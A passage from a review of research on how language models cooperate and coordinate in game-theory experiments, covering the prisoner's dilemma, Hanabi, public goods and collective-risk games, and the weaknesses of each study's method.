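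The models also faced different partners. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit for tat. The nine most capable models played only the fixed programs, and played each combination of game and partner only once. Most of the models reciprocate, so their cooperation rates depend on how their partners behave.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, cooperated in 39.8% of rounds, far less than Opus 4.6. But Haiku's partners had cooperated in the previous round only 50% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus's partners. After the first round, Haiku cooperated about 37% of the time and Opus about 68%. If Haiku had responded to each move as it did but had faced the same mix of moves as Opus, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, closing nearly half of the gap. This estimate is rough because a cooperative model also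 draws more cooperation from partners that reciprocate.

### Changes from one version to the next

A model's successor may cooperate much more or much less than the model did. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in version 2.5 and 56.8% in version 3. All six models were in the group that played each other, so these comparisons are fairer than most.

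GPT-4o Mini defected in about 50% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 94%, so a company that upgraded from one to the other couldn't rely on tests of the old version. Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but the actual increase is a little less than double. The figure of 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by that of GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than GPT-5 Mini.

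The trends don't continue in the larger models either. Cooperation rose from 23.0% of rounds in GPT-5.3 to 48.4% in GPT-5.4, but fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates. But OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so the developer is a weak predictor for those two companies. Anthropic's models are more alike, with four between 69.0% and 71.5% and two at about 40%.

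Coordination varied much less. The 25 models chose matching moves between 62% and 85% of the time, whereas Akata and colleagues had reported that older models coordinated poorly. Affonso's figures don't show that newer models have overcome the problem, because they include matching pennies, a game in which one player loses whenever the coins match. The nine most capable models did coordinate with programs that always chose the same option or alternated between two, but following such a partner is easier than reaching an agreement with one that is also adapting.

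### What models do in the last round

The models knew which round would be the last, so a selfish player had no reason to cooperate in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds and never in the tenth. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate dropped from 47.1% to 1.5%. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6% of ninth rounds and 56.9% of tenth rounds. In the experiments Affonso cites, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time at the end of such games.

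Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, while Gemini 3 Pro builds trust in order to exploit it. The written reasoning fits this account, since the Claude models mention fairness even in the last round and the Gemini 3 models switch from "trust" to "defect". But Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these games. Both explanations predict the same moves here, but their predictions would differ if the prompt stated that nobody could retaliate after round ten. A model that had overlooked this might then defect, while one that valued cooperation would still cooperate.

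This difference barely shows in the two models' overall rates because it affects only one round in ten. A buyer choosing an agent for a series of deals with a known end would need to look at the last round separately.

Affonso also classifies models by how they respond to their partner's previous move, calling the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperate right after their partner defects. That label goes too far, because tit for tat never does so either, yet it forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. To identify a grudge, a researcher would have to check whether the model still defects after its partner has resumed cooperating.

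### The same payoffs in a different story

Changing the story around a game can affect a model's choices more than changing the payoffs. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which three older models played single-round games. One version of the prompt described a business meeting between chief executives, and another described friends looking for a compromise. The payoffs were the same in both, and each model made 300 choices in each version of each game. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

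| Game | GPT-3.5, business | GPT-3.5, friends | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8.7% | 32.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Chicken | 13.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Stag Hunt | 16.7% | 33.7% | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19.0% | 43.3% | 100% | 100% |

In the Prisoner's Delight, cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does. GPT-4's choices in the business story broadly followed the incentives. It always defected in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperated in the Prisoner's Delight. In the story about friends, it cooperated almost every time in all four games, so the payoffs seemed to have little effect on its choices.

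Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues score how stable a model's choices are from one story to another. GPT-3.5 gets the best score of the three models because its choices changed least. But it usually defected even in the Prisoner's Delight, where defecting lowers a player's own payoff, so a high stability score doesn't show that a model takes the payoffs into account.

The figures are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read them off published charts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Its behaviour among friends wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a friend who wants a compromise may reasonably care about the other person's points. The numbers in the prompt would then leave out part of what is at stake. People also cooperate at different rates depending on whether experimenters give the same dilemma a community-minded or a market-minded name. So 0% and 98.7% are both correct measurements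 of GPT-4's cooperation, but neither describes how the model behaves in general.

A model whose choice depends on the order of the options is harder to defend. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Swapping the order of two actions in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

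Such extreme effects were unusual. Bin Tareaf distinguishes changes that present the same information differently, such as turning a table into a narrative, from changes that add or remove information, such as describing the agent as selfish. Across several kinds of game, the first kind of change affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons and the second kind in 56 of 111. So the models responded mostly to what the prompt said, but a researcher who used only one layout could still have chosen one that affected the result.

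### Fixed and changing partners

People cooperate less when their partner keeps changing, because the same partner can't reward or punish them later. In an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested whether five small, freely available models would respond the same way.

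Most models did not cooperate much less when told to expect changing partners. Alibaba's Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and the cooperation rate of Google's Gemma fell only from 93% to 88%. Microsoft's Phi and Meta's Llama cooperated more, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%.

This evidence is weak. Gao and Raffo appear to have run each model for a single series of 100 rounds per condition, and they report no statistical tests. To simulate changing partners, they sent the model a message that its partner would change, then had it play against an agent with no memory rather than a series of different players. In the fixed-partner games, they also told the model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

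Another possible, simpler explanation for Qwen's perfect record is that it picked the first option every time, without considering the payoffs. This would have produced the same 100%, because "blue" always meant cooperate and always came first in the prompt. Affonso guards against this by changing both the letters and their order in the prompts.

### Recall or calculation

Language models may have read about the experiments that researchers use to test them, a problem known as contamination. Just as a model may have memorised the answers to an ordinary exam, it may have memorised what players are supposed to do in the prisoner's dilemma. A researcher could then mistake memorised play for the model's own way of treating a partner.

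Removing the game's name helps only a little, because a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs alone. Affonso's prompts use neutral letters, but the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are very common in the literature.

Bin Tareaf uses a better test by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In one version of the repeated game, cooperation is the better move whatever the partner does. If a model still defects, it is probably repeating the familiar answer instead of responding to the payoffs. Cooperation is harder to interpret, because the model may have calculated the best move or may cooperate in every game. To identify a model that always cooperates, a researcher could use a game in which the move that looks cooperative leaves both players worse off.

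Bin Tareaf's clearest results come from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but people often reject unfair offers. In the altered version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject lower offers and accept higher ones. Bin Tareaf gave every model the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points.

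Only one of the 12 models moved its threshold to the right place, and it was the only one specifically trained to reason. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never showed a clear threshold. Another acquired a threshold, but it was where people's usually is instead of where the new payoffs required. Counting rejections alone would not have revealed most of these differences.

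In Bin Tareaf's test of conventions, agents met in random pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list of ten. They seemed to settle on one without negotiating because they tended to favour the same names from the start, but they had all seen the list in the same order. When each agent got its own random order, they did negotiate. Seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer did so reliably. Shuffling the list, much like Other-Play in Hanabi, removes an accidental clue that all the players share.

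Bin Tareaf concludes that current simulations of this kind can support only exploratory claims. That seems right for the small models in the study. Larger models may be better at following unfamiliar payoffs, but we can't tell from their cooperation rates in the standard game.

### Models in tournaments

A tournament shows how a model does against many different partners. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models against 240 established strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They report that the models did at least as well as the best of these strategies, and that they were nice, retaliated and forgave.

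The report has too many problems to support the ranking. It gives the models' cooperation rate with fixed strategies as 81.4% and their average payoff as 4.25 points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.37 points, even if its partner always cooperates. Singh and colleagues also state that models adapt to a change of strategy both faster and more slowly than people. They compared the models with only ten people. Their prompt also named the game, so a model could have recalled Axelrod's advice rather than discovered it through play.

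### Models that write whole strategies

Researchers can ask a model to write a complete strategy instead of choosing one move at a time. They can then read how the strategy responds to a defection and run it for thousands of rounds without calling the model again.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used this method from Willis and colleagues with four recent models. For each of three kinds of prompt, every model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then turned them into computer programs. One kind of prompt described the game directly, one disguised it as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds.

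Zúñiga Bolívar next simulated populations of 12 agents. Each agent had an attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and picked a random strategy of that type for each match. In this simulation, called a Moran process, agents with higher scores were more likely to reproduce and replace others, until the whole population had the same attitude. The table shows how often aggression took over when the models received the direct prompt. The last row shows what would happen if scores made no difference.

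| Model | Equal numbers at the start, no errors | Equal numbers, 10% of moves go wrong | Two-thirds aggressive at the start, no errors | Two-thirds aggressive, 10% of moves go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

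Aggressive strategies did badly without errors, but most of their disadvantage disappeared when errors were added and aggressive strategies were in the majority. Under those conditions, they took over in an average of 64.5% of simulations across all three prompts, only slightly less than chance.

The prompts told the models to write aggressive strategies, so the results without errors mainly show which strategies score well together. Zúñiga Bolívar instead describes these results as a cooperative bias in the models. Asking the models to criticise and rewrite their work narrowed the gap between the scores of aggressive and cooperative strategies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies scored 61% as much as its cooperative ones with the direct prompt and 91% as much after rewriting. Revision can therefore make a model better at writing strategies that exploit others.

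The neutral strategies reveal more about the models, because the prompt didn't specify either attitude. With the direct prompt, three of the four models wrote neutral strategies that cooperated with each other at least 99.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini's did so 88% of the time.

Three of these models also took part in Affonso's experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash's neutral strategies cooperated with each other in every round, but the model cooperated in only 28.5% of rounds when Affonso asked it for individual moves. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 99.9% and 35.7%. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the partners, the choice of games and a known last round in Affonso's version, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of asking for moves instead of strategies. Still, they show that a model's apparent willingness to cooperate can depend heavily on how it is tested.

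### Hanabi with three kinds of prompt

A language model has to do more in Hanabi than in the prisoner's dilemma. It has to keep track of up to 20 cards in players' hands, remember who knows what, and work out why a teammate chose a particular hint. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five. In the main experiments, all the players in a team were separate copies of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size, with the same ten shuffles of the deck used for every model.

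The researchers compared three prompts:

- Watson gives only the basic facts, such as the visible cards, the remaining tokens and what each player knows directly from hints.
- Sherlock adds everything that the game software can deduce from earlier hints. If a player learns that only their first card is red, for example, the prompt also notes that their other cards are not. It includes advice on strategy and tells the model to estimate probabilities before it moves.
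- Mycroft leaves the deductions to the model. On each turn, the model writes notes about what every player knows, and gets its latest notes back on its next turn.

The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25. With the Sherlock prompt, Grok-3-mini averaged 18.0 in the three-player game and 17.4 in the four-player game. It did well partly by avoiding risks, and it rarely lost lives. Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had lost two lives and then became cautious, sometimes too late.

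Leading reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, averaged more than 13 points even with the Watson prompt, while non-reasoning models averaged less than 10. Some models made elementary mistakes. When the green stack had reached 2, one tried to play a green 5 because it predicted a gain of three points, although the prompt included the rule that players must build each stack in order.

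The extra help in the Sherlock prompt raised most reasoning models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points and o4-mini gained 0.6. But the prompt lowered the scores of all the other models except Mistral Medium 3, which seems to have known little about Hanabi beforehand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points. Ramesh and colleagues found that the models whose scores fell could follow simple instructions, such as playing the safe move, but became confused when they also had to calculate probabilities.

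Scores fell when the models had to keep their own notes. o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with the Sherlock prompt, Grok-3-mini about 2.1 lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 lower each. A check of some of the notes from o4-mini and Grok-3-mini found many errors, such as losing track of which card was which after a player drew a replacement. A poor Hanabi score may therefore reflect poor record-keeping as much as a failure to understand teammates.

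The prompts also changed how the models played. With the Watson prompt, o4-mini discarded cards only when the team had run out of hint tokens, but with the Sherlock prompt it discarded more often. Researchers who want to identify a model's conventions would have to check that the same conventions appear under different prompts.

### Why the Hanabi scores are hard to compare

These averages can be compared only roughly with the 24 points that some trained agents reach with copies of themselves. Ramesh and colleagues make a similar comparison and conclude that language models are still behind. That is probably true of the models they tested, all of which date from 2025 or earlier, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

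Ramesh and colleagues used the lenient scoring rule, under which a team that loses its third life keeps its points. This raises the language models' average scores, especially for models that often lose all their lives. The Sherlock prompt also contains strategy advice that trained agents have to discover for themselves. But those agents may have practised for billions of turns, while most of the language models had no specific Hanabi training.

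The number of games matters too. In a separate comparison of prompts, Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deal ten times with each prompt. Its average with the Watson prompt was 12.2, but would have been 13.2 without one game in which it scored 3. Ten games are enough to separate a model that averages 17 from one that averages 8, but not to rank models half a point apart.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 6 points in two-player Hanabi on an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt. They attribute the difference to unstable testing methods and note that SPIN-Bench doesn't report how many games it used or how it shuffled the cards.

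The way each research team handled invalid answers may have contributed to the difference. DeepSeek's models sometimes replied in the wrong format, and Ramesh and colleagues recommend asking again until the model gives a legal move. A test that treated such replies as failures would give lower scores even if the model played just as well. The scoring rule doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Ramesh and colleagues say they followed SPIN-Bench in keeping the points after a loss. The wording of the prompt isn't an obvious explanation either, because Grok-3-mini averaged 14.5 points with SPIN-Bench's prompt in their five-player deal, more than with Watson. The 8-point difference for the same model is larger than most of the differences between models that people use these benchmarks to measure.

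To compare the models with people, Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 scores from play logs on BoardGameGeek, a website for board game players. The best models reached roughly the 25th percentile of those scores. People who log their games there are probably keener than average, so this may be a demanding standard.

### Mixed teams

Trained agents often play well with copies of themselves but very badly with unfamiliar partners. Ramesh and colleagues looked for the same problem in teams of o4-mini by replacing one player with Grok-3-mini, using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. In five-player games, Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points while taking only a fifth of the turns.

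This is encouraging and has a plausible explanation. Self-play agents invent their own codes, but language models have learned from many of the same human explanations of the game. They also reason about it in ordinary language, which may help them much as reading the game as text helps R3D2. Two models may therefore interpret a hint in the same obvious way without having trained together.

The result could also arise because the models get little extra meaning out of their hints, so they lose little when their conventions differ. Agents that average 24 points with copies of themselves depend much more on precise agreement. The experiment tested only one pair of models and gave both the same detailed instructions, which models working for different companies might not share.

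### Training a model on Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues also tested whether a small model could learn from larger ones. They started with Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters and averaged only about 4.8 points with the Sherlock prompt. Training it to imitate the replies of o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its average by about one point. It learned to hint at 1s early and play them, but in games with four or five players it sometimes became overconfident and lost early.

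Reinforcement learning worked much better. The researchers took positions from games played by o3, used a language model's ratings of every possible move, and rewarded the small model for choosing highly rated moves. Its average rose to about 12.3 points, compared with about 8.1 for GPT-4.1, the best of the models without special training in reasoning, and came within about three points of o4-mini's. Because the rewards didn't depend on the final score, the small model learned to choose moves that another model rated highly. It played only five games for each team size, with different shuffles from those used for the other models.

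The researchers then gave the small model tasks unrelated to Hanabi. In a group guessing game, ten copies of the model each choose a number without seeing the others' choices, and the group learns only whether the total is too high or too low. The group's win rate over 200 games rose from 61% to 73%. A repeat of the test gave nearly the same result, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy on questions about the order of events in very long texts rose from 37.2% to 43.6%. Scores on tests of mathematics and instruction following changed little.

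Training on Hanabi taught the model something useful outside the game, but it may not have been cooperation. In the guessing game, an agent can help its group by tracking earlier feedback and adjusting its number sensibly, without thinking about what the others believe. Hanabi training also rewards careful record-keeping, which would also explain the better answers about long texts. Ramesh and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original. Training another copy on a single-player game that requires as much memory would show whether the gains depend on having teammates.

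## Tests with more than two parties

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, you can punish a defector by defecting in return without hurting anyone else. In a larger group, you can rarely punish only the defector, because what you do to one member usually affects the others too.

### Four players and a shared pot

Economists study cooperation in groups with the public goods game. Suppose four players start with 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the giver. Contributing a token therefore leaves the giver with 0.6 fewer tokens but raises the group's total by 0.6.

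Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write a player's payoff as

(e − c) + αC/N,

where e is the player's starting amount, c is what the player contributes, C is the total contribution, N is the number of players and α is the multiplier. If α lies between 1 and N, each player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, but the group does best if everyone contributes everything. The table shows the payoffs when each of the four players contributes either all 20 tokens or none.

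| Number of contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Suppose one player free-rides and gets 44 tokens while the other three get 24 each. In the next round, one of the contributors retaliates as tit for tat would, by contributing nothing. The free-rider drops from 44 to 36, but the two remaining contributors also lose 8 tokens, dropping from 24 to 16. The retaliator gains 12, so the others can't easily tell whether it meant to punish the free-rider or to free-ride itself.

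The threat of withholding contributions can still work in theory. If all four players stop contributing forever after any defection, a free-rider gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in every later round. Contributing is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. But a single mistake ends cooperation for everyone, and larger groups make more mistakes. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average with two players and about 25 with four.

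Groups can also split into coalitions. Three contributors get 24 tokens each, more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed, so three players could profit from a deal without the fourth, though two could not profit from a deal on their own. Everyone would prefer to be the player left out of the deal, who gets 44. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) uses three players in its own public goods game because that is the smallest group in which anything like a coalition can form.

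Members of a larger group can also find out how a possible partner treated someone else, argue over how much each member should give, or leave and join another group.

Five-player Hanabi does not raise these problems, because the whole team still gets one score. A good result is evidence that the agents can coordinate in a larger team, but not that they can handle conflicts within it.

### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

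In the public goods game, a player cooperates by choosing how much to contribute. In the sequential social dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues built, agents have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to, so the researchers judged whole policies instead of single moves. In Gathering, they measured how often an agent fired its beam while both players were active, and in Wolfpack, how often the two wolves caught their prey together.

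Agents got no reward for firing the beam itself, but they learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the other player for longer, because the shooter could then collect more apples alone. When apples were very plentiful, agents had no reason to fight over them.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone because it takes coordination. So an agent may appear peaceful only because it hasn't learned to fight, and researchers can't assume that a more capable agent trained in the same way will be peaceful too.

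Leibo and colleagues used two learning agents in each game, but later researchers have used more. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses four agents in Gathering and ten in the full version of Clean Up, where an agent loses one point for cleaning the river.

### When one program controls every player

A ten-player game can have fewer than ten decision-makers. Gallego had one language model write a Python program to play the game and another revise the first model's instructions and tools. The same program then controlled all the agents. The aim was to raise the group's total reward in some runs and the worst-off agent's reward in others.

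In Clean Up, the model revising the instructions always added a fairness rule, usually a cleaning rota, when the aim was to help the worst-off agent, but never when the aim was the highest total. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the program, the worst-off agent's score rose from between −99 and −84 under the original instructions to 290 under the revised ones. The group's total was only about 1% lower than when the total was the only aim.

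Finding a rota that benefits the worst-off agent with almost no loss to the group is useful, but it doesn't show that any agent resisted the temptation to free-ride. Gallego acknowledges that using a single program for all the agents turns the social dilemma into a problem of joint scheduling. The program knows each agent's number, so the agents can still behave differently from one another, but none of them can change the program for its own benefit.

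In the four-person public goods game, a player who alone contributes one more token gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6 overall. If a shared program makes all four players contribute one more token, each gets back 1.6 and comes out 0.6 ahead. A program that had to treat all the players alike would therefore make them contribute everything, even if it were designed only to maximise the first player's score.

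Researchers can also remove the conflict by changing the rewards. *CoDreamer* (2024) describes experiments with four games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests, in which every agent received the sum of all the agents' rewards. The agents made separate decisions but had identical goals, as in Hanabi. This was a reasonable way to study communication, which was the subject of the research, but success in these versions isn't evidence that the agents can handle a conflict of interest.

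Researchers could test whether a cooperative arrangement would survive such a conflict by replacing one agent with another that learns separately and receives only its own reward. If the new agent stops taking its turn at cleaning, the arrangement depended on central control.

### Unfamiliar populations in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot with about 85 test scenarios. The collection had more than 50 games and 250 scenarios by the time Tešić, Zhao and colleagues described it in *Beyond the high score* (2025). Each scenario combines a physical environment, called the substrate, with a background population of agents that the designers prepared. The agents under test are called the focal population.

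Focal agents can practise in the substrate beforehand, but they don't know whom they will meet in the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents may otherwise adapt more and more closely to one another, which researchers could mistake for progress. Cross-play in Hanabi addresses the same danger, but Melting Pot also includes partners whose interests conflict with the agent's own. Focal agents may be "residents", who form the majority, or "visitors", who join a group with its own established habits.

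An agent's score is the average reward of the focal population, and whether this encourages cooperation depends on the agent's role. In the four-person public goods game, a single visitor among three reliable contributors would score 44 by free-riding and 32 by contributing, so a high score as a visitor can come from exploiting the others. Three residents playing with one reliable contributor would score 28 each if they all free-rode and 32 if they all contributed.

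An average score also doesn't show how much each agent contributed. Game theorists measure this with the Shapley value, which averages how much difference a player makes to every group it could join. The number of groups doubles with each extra player, so researchers usually have to estimate the value. In a ten-player game, each player could join 512 combinations of the others, counting the empty one.

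Twenty-three teams entered a Melting Pot contest that tested their agents on 51 unseen scenarios. The organisers reported that the winner had used hand-written rules tailored to particular environments. Melting Pot allows this because developers know the environments in advance, but not the partners their agents will meet.

To find out what the contest scores measured, Tešić and colleagues labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to require, then used a statistical model to estimate each agent's abilities from how well it did in different scenarios. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no prosocial abilities, while some lower-scoring entries seemed to have stronger cooperative abilities.

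Tešić and colleagues suspect that some teams targeted scenarios in which cooperation brought little advantage. The winner's method is consistent with this, but the scores alone can't show what the teams intended. The ability estimates also depend on the labels, which the researchers say need to be more complete and overlap less. Still, there is enough evidence to doubt that the contest ranking shows which agents cooperate best.

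### Language agents in the Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar contest for language agents, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. In Concordia, agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do and a game master decides what happens, much as in a tabletop role-playing game. The contest's five environments involved choosing a pub, haggling, collective action by workers, forming a state and taking part in a reality show.

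Entrants wrote code that could store memories, do calculations or reorganise what the agent observed, but they didn't choose the language model it used. This kept teams with larger budgets from winning simply by using a better model. It also means the contest compared ways of using a model, not the models themselves.

The agents played in both resident and visitor roles, with partners such as naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers ranked the agents on new ones. The five best agents then played each other to decide the winner.

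Smith and colleagues tried to prevent exploiters from scoring well. They designed scenarios in which an agent could succeed only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. Their protocol scores an agent by the proportion of the group that plays cooperatively, so they had to decide beforehand which strategies counted as cooperative. This avoided the difficult task of weighing one player's gain against another's loss, but it made the score depend on their judgement. Workers who act together, for example, cooperate with each other but not with their employer, and the designers have to choose which relationship to measure.

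Some agents had moderate success at negotiating. They did much worse in situations that called for persuasion or for enforcing a norm.

### Who pays for punishment

Players can enforce a norm without hurting innocent players if they can punish free-riders individually. Suppose each player in the four-person public goods game can pay one token to take three away from a player of their choice. A free-rider gains 12 tokens compared with full cooperation, so the others can cancel the gain by spending four tokens in total, and contributors who don't punish lose nothing. But each of the three contributors would rather the others paid. Economists call this a second-order dilemma, because paying for punishment is itself a contribution to a public good.

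Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether language models would spend their own tokens to punish or reward each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy chose between two groups. Both groups had a shared pot, but only one let members punish or reward each other. Spending one token on punishment removed three from the punished member, while spending one on a reward gave the recipient one. The prompts explained the rules but didn't tell the models what to aim for. The table shows some of the results.

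| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices to join the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become free-riders. The reasoning models did contribute less on average than the others, but only some of them free-rode. The label fits o1-mini and o1-preview well, though the researchers ran o1-preview only once. With medium reasoning, o3-mini never contributed 5 tokens or fewer and mostly contributed about half its tokens, whatever happened.

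People in the original version of this experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. They punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas all the models rewarded more often than they punished. In this game, a reward only moves a token from one player to another. Groups that relied on rewards still cooperated, but their members were copies of models that rarely free-rode, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewards would control a determined free-rider.

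The players also got new labels in every round, so nobody could keep track of a particular free-rider or build up a good name.

### A shared target and a risk of disaster

Some group efforts pay off only if the total contribution is large enough. Researchers study these with the collective-risk game, originally designed with climate change in mind. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a version in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions over all ten rounds reach 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose everything with probability p.

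If each player contributes an equal share of 20 units, the group meets the target and each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. The two options pay the same on average when p is 1/2. When p is lower, the group does better on average by contributing nothing.

The players may also have to bargain, because an equal split isn't the only stable one. A set of contributions is an equilibrium if it adds up to exactly 120 and no player contributes more than 40p, where p is the risk. When the risk is 90%, two players could pay nothing while the other four pay 30 each. Those four would each keep 10 units, which is more than the 4 that any one of them could expect by refusing to pay.

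Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. Four contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Most also contributed when there was no risk, although this lowered their own payoffs and helped nobody. The researchers later used plainer wording and told the models that only their own cash payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions with the original prompt and the revised one.

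| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. A player that strongly fears losing everything might pay 20 units even when the risk is 10%, so the other models' steady contributions aren't necessarily mistakes. But fear can't explain paying when there is no risk. Two models nearly stopped doing so when given the instruction about payoffs, so their earlier payments seem to have been a default for when they had no stated goal.

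Counting only how often groups reached the target would have missed much of this. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite groups and Grok 4.20 groups both succeeded every time. But averaged over all risk levels, each Gemini player kept 20 units and each Grok player kept only 5, because Grok players went on contributing after their group had reached the target. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of this waste may have come from addition errors.

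Further problems appeared in groups that mixed different models. Qwen usually contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of Gemini alone always reached it. The Gemini players contributed exactly an equal share, so they had nothing extra to cover a partner that stopped early. More generous players could make up for Qwen's missing contribution, but several models contributed less when they had generous partners.

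The researchers also had each model play with five players scripted to follow simple rules. The models made the best possible choices in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be an equal share.

Huynh and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people copied the models that earned the most. Within any one group, whoever contributes least earns most. So when the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen, the lowest contributor. At 90% risk, 47% of groups would then reach the target, compared with 76% if people chose models at random. In a population of 30 with changing groups, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The larger population allowed comparisons between groups, so a model could lose out by making its own group fail.

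These results cover five models and one game, with ten games per condition. They are still a strong reason not to test a model only with its own copies, because six copies that always pay an equal share look the same as six that have carefully weighed the risk.

### Arrangements that make cooperation pay

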